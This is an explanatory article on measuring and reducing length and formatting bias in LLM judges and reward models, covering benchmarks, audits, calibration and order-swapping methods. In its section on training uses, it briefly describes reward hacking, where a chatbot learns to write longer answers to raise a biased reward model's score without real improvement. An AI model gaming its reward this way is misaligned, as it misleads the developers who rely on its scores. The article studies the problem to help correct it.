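# Reducing length and style bias in LLM judges: calibration, contrastive debiasing and mixed panels

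## What an LLM judge does and what counts as a superficial preference

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the answers of other language models. Open-ended requests have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so a developer who wants to compare two chatbots will often give both the same questions and use a third model to pick the better answers. Many LLM judges are known to favor an answer because it is longer, has headings and bullet points, or sounds confident. These features are superficial because they can change without making the answer better or worse. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this preference, but it is hard to tell whether a correction worked because people also like long and tidy answers.

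### Forms of judge, and where the verdicts go

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the basic forms of LLM judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it. Either form can include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores are likely to shift more if the judge model changes.

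In both forms the judge works from a prompt. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints a template that contains the question, two responses, and instructions to rate the responses' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail and give each an overall score from 1 to 10. Including "level of detail" affects what counts as a bias.

A reward model needs no such prompt and writes no text. Its builders take a language model, replace the layer that produces words with one that produces a single number, and train it on pairs in which a person has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the usual formula. If the two answers get scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

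P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, regardless of why it won. If longer answers won more often in the training pairs, a model that adds points for length will fit those pairs better, so training encourages the model to score answers that way.

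*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tests a newer form, the typed decision model. It takes a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, again without writing text. Most of these models are ordinary LLMs fine-tuned for the purpose. At the median, a 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typed decision model.

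Some of the verdicts end up on leaderboards. Arena, which runs a public ranking of chatbots, trained a reward model on millions of human votes and now uses it to score new models before enough people have voted on them. It introduced these scores on 30 July 2026 under the label AutoEval. A judge's random mistakes average out over enough questions, but a preference for length skews the results in the same direction every time. Adding questions does not correct this, and a developer can raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

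In an early study, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, while GPT-4's grade for its chat answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. They concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the gain in GPT-4's grade is surely real, since a base model that has never seen a conversation is a poor assistant, but we can't tell how much from these two scores.

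Other verdicts are used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot is trained to produce answers that a reward model scores higher. If the reward model favors length, the chatbot can raise its score on every prompt by writing longer answers, with no gain in knowledge. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a route to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring without improving its answers. A pairwise judge that favors length can cause the same problem one step earlier, when it labels the preference pairs used to train the reward model.

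### Bias and error

Zhou and colleagues also define judgment bias. Ideally, a verdict depends only on Q, the qualities of the answers that matter for the task. In practice, it may also depend on Z, the irrelevant attributes of each answer, and on C, the context in which the answers appear, such as their order. The judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically changes the verdict while Q stays fixed. Judgment error, by contrast, occurs when the judge assesses Q incorrectly because it lacks the knowledge or cannot follow the reasoning.

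*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of answers that illustrates the difference between length bias and judgment error. The question asks for the dot product of (−3, 5) and (−2, 1). Answer A names the method, multiplies the matching entries, and adds 6 and 5 to get 11. Answer B also gets 11, but uses loose terms such as "top numbers" and "bottom numbers". Suppose a judge picks A, and another language model then lengthens B with chatty filler that adds no mathematics. If the judge now switches to B, that is length bias. If B had instead kept its original length but ended on 12, and the judge picked it because it failed to check the sum, that would be judgment error.

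Failing to spot a wrong answer and preferring an answer for superficial reasons call for different fixes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on math questions. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then shown its solution as a reference. A reference gives the judge something it was missing, but it would not obviously help a judge that can see both answers are right and still prefers the longer one. Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier benchmarks for mixing up the two problems. Ye and colleagues, for instance, count failing to notice a broken reasoning step as a bias.

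Superficial preferences are harder to identify in practice than the definition suggests. Pooling all but two of their tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, against 3% of those above 0.9. A judge is easier to sway when it can barely tell which answer is better, so part of what a test records as bias may well come from weak judgment.

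Length is the hardest feature to fit into this scheme. A longer answer may be more complete, with a caveat or a second example that the short one lacks, and then Q has changed along with Z. Padding is meant to avoid this by adding words without content, but filler can make an answer worse because the reader has to get through it. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the LLM judges of 2026 mark padding down where GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. That could be a bias in the other direction, but the judges might also be right to change their verdict, because the paired answers in that test differ mainly in clarity and padding the clearer one could make it the less clear of the two.

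Whether a preference counts as superficial also depends on the judge's instructions. Under the template that Wang and colleagues reprint, the judge must consider level of detail, while under the prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, it must ignore length. A judge that gives credit for a fuller answer is following the first prompt but may be violating the second. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, arguing that it would be unreasonable to exclude detail, fluency and formality altogether because people value them.

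*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a different definition, with human preference as the standard. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as those where one answer is longer, and tests whether the judge's confidence in an answer matches how often people prefer it. A judge that favors longer answers exactly as much as people do has no length bias by this definition but may have a lot by the padding test, so a correction can succeed by one definition and fail by the other. The paper acknowledges that its measure does not establish whether length causes the verdict.

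### Agreement with human raters

Human agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge's verdict matches the human label. It depends heavily on how ties are counted. In the main experiment of Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when ties were a third possible verdict, and 85% when only clear preferences were included. Random guessing would give 33% and 50%, respectively. Dropping the ties also removed more than a third of the votes. The experts agreed with one another 63% and 81% of the time, so agreement near 100% is not a realistic expectation for a judge.

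Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs without ties, the human prefers the longer answer in 70, the judge prefers it in 90, and they agree on 70. Two raters choosing independently at those rates would still agree on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.12, which is only slightly better than chance.

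If the researcher instead records the same verdicts as "first answer" and "second answer", with the order shuffled, both raters use each label about half the time. Expected agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.40, even though no verdict has changed. Kappa corrects for how often each rater uses each label, so it reveals a preference for length only if the labels are related to length.

Kappa is worth reporting alongside raw agreement. Wang and colleagues report both for 80 questions, with win, tie and lose as the labels. ChatGPT as a judge reached 44.4% agreement, which looks respectable for three options, but its kappa was only 0.06. Three human annotators averaged 71.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.54. The human figures are somewhat inflated because each annotator had cast one of the three votes behind the majority label used as the answer key.

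Neither number measures bias. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, show a labeled pair of responses from earlier work with no discernible difference in quality, where the label may reflect one person's preference for longer responses. A judge with the same preference gets credit for agreeing with that label. Removing the preference would make the judge less biased but also less likely to agree with the label on that pair.

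### Human-labeled test sets

Four collections of human judgments come up again and again in tests of corrections.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and math. Six models answered them, and 58 expert-level labelers, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names keeps people from judging a model by its reputation. Voters still see the length and formatting of each answer, which is partly why the ranking has a "style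 control", according to Arena's *FAQ*.

LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, consists of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. Expert annotators agree on 94% of them. The researchers filtered and edited existing preference data to make the 100 pairs in the Natural set. The other 319 pairs are adversarial, with a wrong answer that tends to look better than the right one. In the Neighbor set, the wrong answer responds to a similar instruction from the same dataset, and in GPTInst it responds to a variant of the instruction that GPT-4 wrote. For GPTOut, GPT-4 directly wrote an attractive but unhelpful answer. The researchers built the Manual set by hand. They also discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, so a below-chance score for ChatGPT on these sets is partly due to this selection.

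RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) contains about 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Of the 456 pairs in its "Chat Hard" section, 419 come from LLMBar and 37 from MT-Bench, so gains on LLMBar and Chat Hard are mostly the same result counted twice. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor with new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it.

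None of the four benchmarks isolates the effect of length. LLMBar's wrong answers may be more polished or better formatted as well as longer, and many RewardBench pairs differ only by a bug in the code. Higher accuracy on these benchmarks suggests a better judge, but it doesn't measure length bias.

### Calibration and the other corrections

Papers on this subject use "calibration" to mean three different things. Wang and colleagues ask the judge to write its reasons before scoring, repeat this several times with the answers in both orders, and average the scores. Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimate how good an answer looks on the surface and subtract a weighted version of that estimate from the judge's score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses the statistical sense, in which people should agree with about 80% of the verdicts that a judge gives with 80% confidence.

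A judge can be calibrated overall, in the statistical sense, and still be biased. It might be right in 80% of its 80%-confident verdicts because it is right in 90% of them when it picks the shorter answer and 70% when it picks the longer one. Lukassen and colleagues found that better-calibrated typed decision models were no less biased. Multicalibration, the method behind *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, therefore requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of comparisons at once.

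The corrections differ mainly in which part of the judging process they change. Multiple-evidence calibration and order swapping change how the judge is prompted. Subtractive calibration adjusts its score afterward. Regression models how the verdicts depend on differences in length and formatting, then predicts what they would have been if those differences were zero. Multicalibration uses human labels to adjust the judge's confidence. Contrastive training changes the judge itself by training it on pairs in which the worse answer looks better superficially. A panel leaves each judge unchanged and combines the verdicts of several judges, preferably from different model families, by a fixed rule such as a majority vote.

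## Measuring length and style preference in a judge

Before correcting a judge, a developer needs to know the strength and direction of its preference. Some judges favor long answers and others penalize them, so a correction that helps one judge can make another worse. The most direct way to measure the preference is to give the judge pairs of answers that have the same content in two forms and count how often it picks each form.

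### The audit, step by step

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measures length and style preference with pairs of answers built from 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. In each style pair, one answer uses markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other gives the same content in plain prose. In each length pair, one answer elaborates on the other without adding new facts. The judge can choose A, B or a tie, and an unbiased judge should choose a tie because neither answer has better content.

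The judge then evaluates every pair in both orders. Soumik's style pairs originally always put the markdown answer first, so a judge that favored the first answer would have appeared to favor markdown. A later revision added a copy of each pair with the order reversed. Order effects can also come from how a model breaks ties. Lukassen and colleagues found three typed decision models that return the first option whenever they rate both equally likely.

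Third, the auditor records which form won, not which slot. Soumik's analysis originally got this wrong. The expansion was meant to be answer A in every length pair, but in 16 of the 50 pairs it was shorter than the answer it was supposed to expand, so counting wins for answer A as wins for length gave the wrong result. One line in the paper, apparently left over from before the correction, still says that all five judges prefer shorter answers, but in the corrected figures three of the five prefer longer ones.

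The fourth step is to compute the signed bias score:

b = (share of verdicts for the answer with the feature) − (share of verdicts for the answer without it)

Ties count toward the total but for neither side. The score runs from −1, when the judge always avoids the feature, to +1, when it always picks it. Suppose a judge sees 50 style pairs in both orders and gives these verdicts:

| Order shown | Markdown wins | Prose wins | Ties |
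|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown first | 35 | 8 | 7 |
| Prose first | 25 | 17 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The style bias is 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35. Using only the first order would have given (35 − 8) / 50 = +0.54. The difference of 0.19 is position bias, which can be confirmed by counting wins by slot. The first answer won 35 + 17 = 52 times and the second won 8 + 25 = 33 times, which gives (52 − 33) / 100 = +0.19.

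A judge that calls a tie on every pair scores 0, and so does one that picks markdown half the time and prose the other half. Reporting the share of ties distinguishes the two.

Finally, human raters judge the same pairs, because readers may find markdown easier to use, in which case a tie is the wrong standard. If the raters' preference in the example were +0.15, the judge's would exceed it by 0.20. The raters should have the same three options as the judge, since people who have to pick a side will pick markdown more often than people who can call a tie.

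### Separating length from quality

Because longer answers often have more content as well as more words, Soumik uses two sets of pairs to separate length from quality.

In each of the 50 expansion pairs, the long answer adds words to the short one but no content. The short answers average 64 words and the long ones 178, or about 2.8 times as many. A judge biased toward length will pick the long answer, while one that scores only content will call a tie or pick the short one.

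In the 25 truncation pairs, the longer answer is better, so a good judge should pick it. Soumik made these pairs by taking thorough answers averaging 485 words and cutting them at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length. The pairs help interpret a score of 0 on the expansions, which could mean either that the judge ignores padding or that its choices don't depend on the answers' content at all. In the second case, it would pick the complete answer in only about half of the truncation pairs.

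Soumik ran both tests, along with the style pairs, on five judges between April and June 2025, using a minimal prompt with no correction:

| Judge | Length bias (expansions) | Picked the complete answer (truncations) | Style bias (markdown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
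| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave padding no credit but nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, so they were responding to content. The truncation result is much less informative for the other three judges, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100%. Soumik nevertheless takes the result as evidence that all five can recognize completeness.

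With only 50 pairs, a score near zero has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28 if the judge rarely calls ties. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which is too few to show a bias against length. The positive scores for Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough to rule out chance.

The expansion pairs less clearly deserve a tie. Sixty-four words is brief for a coding or math answer, and some readers would welcome the elaboration even if it contains no new facts. Soumik had no human raters judge the length pairs, so the +0.44 can't be compared with human preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and people may be wordy in other ways. In the 16 pairs where the expansion came out shorter, the longer answer is the unpadded original.

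### Markdown and human readers

Style bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama 3.3-70B, for which the two were about equal. To find out whether people share the style preference, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the style pairs, with the markdown displayed as headings and bullets and the order shuffled separately for each reader. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3-70B 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

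These percentages understate Llama's preference. It picked prose in only 3% of the pairs and called the rest ties, whereas the two people never called a tie. On the signed scale, Llama scores +0.70 on these pairs and the people score +0.13. GPT-4o matches the people on both measures, also scoring +0.13 on the signed scale.

Two readers provide a weak human baseline. One picked markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik puts the margin of error on the human rate at about 13 percentage points, which would allow a true rate as high as 70%. Llama's 73% is barely above that, although the other three judges are well above it. The margin also assumes 60 independent verdicts, and two people are too few to show how much readers in general differ. One of the two also knew what the study was testing. Soumik excluded a third volunteer, who clicked "Response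 1" for all 30 pairs.

Llama's figure is +0.70 on the 30 pairs, compared with +0.40 on the full set in both orders. The 30 pairs may also include more of the questions where markdown does well, or the difference may be because the judges' figures for these pairs come from only one order.

The preference for markdown varies with the subject of the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every math pair, for a score of +1.00, but scored only +0.25 and 0.00 on creative writing. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help with technical answers, in which case some of the preference is reasonable. Human ratings by topic would settle this, but 30 pairs are too few to split across five topics.

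GPT-4o's style preference also varies by topic. Its style score is +0.40 on factual questions, +0.35 on both math and instruction following, −0.15 on coding and −0.45 on creative writing, which average to a nearly neutral +0.10. A developer who uses GPT-4o to compare chatbots on creative writing would have a substantial bias toward plain prose that they couldn't predict from the overall score.

### How often a feature overturns a correct verdict

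The signed bias score measures how a judge chooses between equally good answers. In most real comparisons one answer is better, and a developer may care more about whether length or formatting can make the judge pick the worse one. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues (2026), measures this for 12 kinds of bias, including length and formatting (which they call "beauty").

The test uses 500 answer pairs for each bias, sampled from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people have marked the better answer in each pair. For every bias except length, it uses only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one, so that length doesn't interfere.

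Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrites both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one, with instructions to leave everything else unchanged. In a formatting pair, the feature is headings and bold type. In a length pair, the model shortens the better answer and lengthens the worse one.

Rewriting an answer can change its content as well as its style. Shortening a good answer, for example, may remove something the reader needed and make the other answer the better one. Zhou and colleagues therefore have Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers, and they keep a pair only if its verdict still matches the human label. This filter removed roughly 40% of each set, leaving 291 length pairs and 304 formatting pairs.

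The filter is Gemini 2.5 Pro, an LLM judge that had the highest style bias and the second-highest length bias of the five judges in Soumik's tests. When it picks the wrong answer because of the added formatting, the filter drops the pair. The remaining pairs are ones where the feature did not mislead Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they probably understate how often it would mislead other judges.

The result is the bias sensitivity rate:

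BSR = (verdicts that were correct before the rewriting and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were correct before the rewriting)

If a judge gets 200 of the original pairs right and 50 of those verdicts become wrong, its rate is 25%. Pairs the judge got wrong at first don't count, which keeps some of its ordinary errors out of the measure.

Zhou and colleagues tested three types of judge: general-purpose language models that follow a judging prompt, language models fine-tuned to write judgments, and reward models. Their rates for length and formatting, in percent, were:

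| Type | Judge | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Prompted | Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 |
| Prompted | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2 | 42.2 |
| Prompted | o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Prompted | DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| Prompted | Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Prompted | Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuned | Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 61.9 |
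| Fine-tuned | JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuned | Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 31.8 | 38.4 |
| Reward model | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | 30.8 | 40.4 |
| Reward model | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2 | 46.8 |
| Reward model | GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4 | 50.2 |
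| Reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Reward model | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 22.2 |

The fine-tuned judges did worst, with median rates of about 55% for length and 51% for formatting. Zhou and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches judges to rely on superficial cues. They may be right, but these judges are also much smaller than Claude-3.7-Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, so we can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and size from this table.

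Formatting overturned more verdicts than length in six of the seven reward models. The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two Skywork models that share a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The newer one was trained on more and better-filtered preference data. Formatting overturned its verdicts less than half as often as the older one's (20.4% against 46.8%), and length overturned them somewhat less often.

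Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning before the verdict reduces bias, but the evidence is mixed for length bias. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had length bias rates of 30.5% and 22.5%, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning phase, had a rate of 13.0%.

The bias sensitivity rate doesn't correct for chance. A judge whose verdicts on some close pairs vary from run to run will have a positive rate even if the feature has no effect on it. The rate also leaves out verdicts that change from wrong to right. Averaged over all 12 biases, Qwen3-8B had a rate of 22.2%. Since it was right on 75.8% of the original pairs, about 17 in every 100 verdicts went from right to wrong. But its accuracy fell by only about 10 points, so some 6 or 7 verdicts in 100 must have gone from wrong to right. A preference for superficial features doesn't explain those changes.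 Some may be due to chance, and others may have occurred because rewriting made the better answer easier to recognize.

A judge that penalizes length will also do well on this test, because the worse answer is always the one with added words. This hardly mattered with older judges, because most of them favored longer answers.

### Judges released in 2026

The largest recent audit suggests that length bias has almost disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MT-Bench. They used the benchmark's existing answers rather than constructing pairs, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. Every judge's correlation was below 0.011, where 0 means no linear relationship. The paper recommends that people who validate judges stop making length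 bias a main focus, but cautions that the result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring.

That recommendation goes too far. All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21, but the two audits give conflicting results for them. Llama 3.3-70B, with a length bias of +0.44 on the expansion pairs, has a correlation of 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, which leaned toward shorter answers, has a higher correlation of 0.0035.

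The correlations may be low partly because MT-Bench answers come from six models of very different ability. Many pairs therefore have a clear winner, and length can decide only the close ones. If so, the low correlations suggest that length bias matters little when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but they don't rule it out when comparing two strong models.

The correlation is also hard to interpret because it mixes the effects of length and quality. If the better answers in a set tend to be longer, an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation, and a judge that dislikes length may show none. A judge that likes moderately long answers but dislikes very long ones could also show a correlation near zero. Existing answers are more useful when the auditor also has human verdicts on them and can check whether the judge favors the longer answer more than people do. Multicalibration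 error is a measure of this kind.

Padding tests on recent judges do find an effect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same string of harmless filler to answers from LLMBar. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax M2 series. The newest model in that series, MiniMax M2.7, has a correlation of 0.0004 in Norman and colleagues' audit. The 0.13 may be low because a capable judge can recognize a fixed string as filler. The figure for Qwen3-1.7B probably reflects weak judgment more than a preference for length, since the model picked the right answer in only 46% of LLMBar pairs.

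Lukassen and colleagues ran the most careful padding test of judges from 2026, building on CALM, a collection of bias tests by Ye and colleagues. In CALM's length test, a language model pads the worse of two answers with redundant sentences, and the robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. This rate ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 for six judges from 2024.

Some verdicts change even when a judge sees an identical prompt twice, so CALM also reports a consistency rate, the share of verdicts that survive a plain repetition. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other:

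excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

In Ye and colleagues' figures, the excess is 0.998 − 0.977, or about 0.02, for GPT-4o and 0.994 − 0.884, or 0.11, for Qwen2. Padding changed about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts and 11% of Qwen2's beyond what repetition would have changed. The excess can be slightly too low for an inconsistent judge, because a chance reversal sometimes cancels one that the padding caused. If padding would reverse 20 verdicts in 100 and chance reverses 10, about 2 verdicts are reversed twice and end up unchanged. The auditor sees 26 changes, subtracts the 10 due to chance, and records an excess of 16 instead of 20.

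The correction for chance matters when judges differ in consistency. The median typed decision model looks less biased than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of 11 tests when measured by the robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess. The typed models rarely change a verdict by chance, which improves their robustness rate.

CALM's length test, like JudgeBiasBench, pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding passes. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also padded the better answer in each of the 500 pairs. They counted a judge as biased if it changed at least 5% of its verdicts beyond chance, even at the low end of the confidence interval. By this standard, all five of their 2026 LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were biased, as were three of the eight typed decision models.

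Even if some of those changed verdicts are justified, a developer can no longer assume that an uncorrected judge favors long answers. Penalizing length would probably make these five judges worse.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used CALM's tests to compare diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once, with judges that write word by word. The diffusion judges kept about 3 percentage points more of their verdicts in the length test. Across nine biases they led by 4.7 points, but by less than one point without Claude Haiku 4.5, so most of their advantage may come from that model's weak results.

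There is less evidence on style than on length for 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues had answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, which affected both typed decision models and 2026 LLM judges. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. How much of this is bias is debatable. One angry rewrite of a math answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many readers would mark it down too. No people rated the rewritten answers, so the judges' preferences can't be compared with human ones.

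None of these 2026 audits tested markdown, which was the largest bias in Soumik's data. The high style scores come from judges current in mid-2025, and newer models may have changed as much on formatting as on length. Soumik's pairs are public, and running the 50 style pairs in both orders takes only 100 calls to the judge.

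## Asking for reasons first, sampling several times and swapping the order

The simplest corrections change only how a developer queries the judge, so they need no training and, in their basic form, no human labels. The developer can ask for reasons before a score, sample several judgments of the same pair, and present the answers in both orders. Wang and colleagues combined all three in 2023 to reduce position bias. Tests on newer judges show that these steps often improve agreement with humans but do little to reduce length and style bias.

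### The procedure

In the template that Wang and colleagues started from, the judge outputs two scores and then explains them. A language model generates each token based only on the text before it, so an explanation that follows the scores can't have influenced them. Wang and colleagues reversed the order, so that the judge first compares the answers in writing and then gives each a score from 1 to 10.

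In multiple-evidence calibration, the judge does this k times for the same pair. The developer sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is, high enough that the reasons differ from run to run. Balanced position calibration then repeats the k runs with the answers swapped. Each answer ends up with 2k scores, and its final score is their average:

final score = (sum of its k scores in first position + sum of its k scores in second position) / 2k

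The answer with the higher average wins. Here is a made-up example with k = 3, a short answer and a long one:

| Run | Order | Short answer | Long answer | Result for the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short first | 8 | 7 | Win |
| 2 | Short first | 8 | 7 | Win |
| 3 | Short first | 9 | 7 | Win |
| 4 | Long first | 6 | 9 | Loss |
| 5 | Long first | 7 | 9 | Loss |
| 6 | Long first | 8 | 8 | Tie |
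| Average | | 7.67 | 7.83 | |

The short answer would have won by 1.33 points on the first three runs alone, and the long answer by 1.67 on the last three. This judge gives whichever answer comes first an advantage of about 1.5 points. Each answer comes first in three of the six runs, so the advantage cancels out and the long answer wins by 0.17.

A preference for length does not cancel out when the scores are averaged. Suppose this judge gives the longer answer half a point more than its content deserves. It does so in all six runs, so the long answer's average includes the full half point. Without it, the long answer would average 7.33 and lose. Raising k to 100 would reduce the random variation between runs but would not remove the half point.

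Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, prove a general version of this for order. The expected squared error of an averaged prediction has two parts. One comes from the gap between the correct answer and the model's average over every possible order, and the other comes from having tried only some of the orders. Averaging over orders reduces only the second part.

Two answers have only two orders, so one swap covers both. Rotating three answers, however, gives only ABC, BCA and CAB. This puts each answer in each position once but never reverses the circular order, which can also affect a judge. Yuan and Yuan recommend sets of orders that include the reverse of each order. On multiple-choice questions with six options, six rotations left 13.5% of the order-related variance in the averaged predictions of Qwen3.8-27B, while six orders chosen this way left 5.2%.

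### Sending uncertain cases to people

Wang and colleagues also use the 2k runs to decide which cases need a human. They count how often the first answer wins, ties or loses, turn the counts into shares p, and compute the entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

In the example, the short answer has three wins, two losses and a tie, which gives an entropy of 1.01. Entropy ranges from 0, when all six runs agree, to 1.10, when wins, losses and ties are equally common. The developer ranks the cases from highest to lowest entropy and sends the highest-ranked (20% in the original test) to human annotators, whose verdicts replace the judge's.

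This rule finds cases where the judge is unsure, but it will miss the worst cases of length bias, because a strong preference for length makes a judge more consistent. If the judge picks the longer answer in all six runs, the entropy is 0 and the case is never sent to a person.

### The original test

The 2023 test used 80 questions, each with an answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot. Position bias was severe at the time. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 favored the first answer instead, and swapping the order changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a much weaker chatbot, swapping the order changed only 5% of its verdicts.

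The table gives each method's agreement with the majority vote of three human annotators, along with GPT-4's kappa and cost:

| Method | GPT-4 agreement | GPT-4 kappa | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 | 44.4% |
| Reasons first, one run | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 | 52.6% |
| Reasons first, k = 3 | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 | 53.2% |
| Reasons first, k = 6 | 60.9% | 0.33 | $6.38 | 55.6% |
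| Reasons first, k = 3 in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 | 58.7% |
| The same, with people on 20% of cases | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 | 71.3% |

Six runs in one order cost the same as three runs in each order, so comparing those two rows isolates the effect of swapping. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4, little more than one question out of 80, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT. All the automatic steps together added 9.8 points for GPT-4, or about eight questions. ChatGPT's agreement leveled off or fell slightly beyond three samples in each order, at k = 5 and k = 7.

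The last row overstates the gain from human review. The human verdicts are the same majority votes that make up the answer key, so the 16 cases sent to people automatically count as correct. GPT-4's total rose from 50 correct to 59, so it had been wrong on nine of the 16. The entropy rule finds errors better than chance, since 16 cases picked at random would have included about six. But a developer whose annotators sometimes disagree with the key would gain less than 11 points.

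Wang and colleagues set out to remove position bias and did not measure length or style bias. Either bias could have increased alongside the gains in the table.

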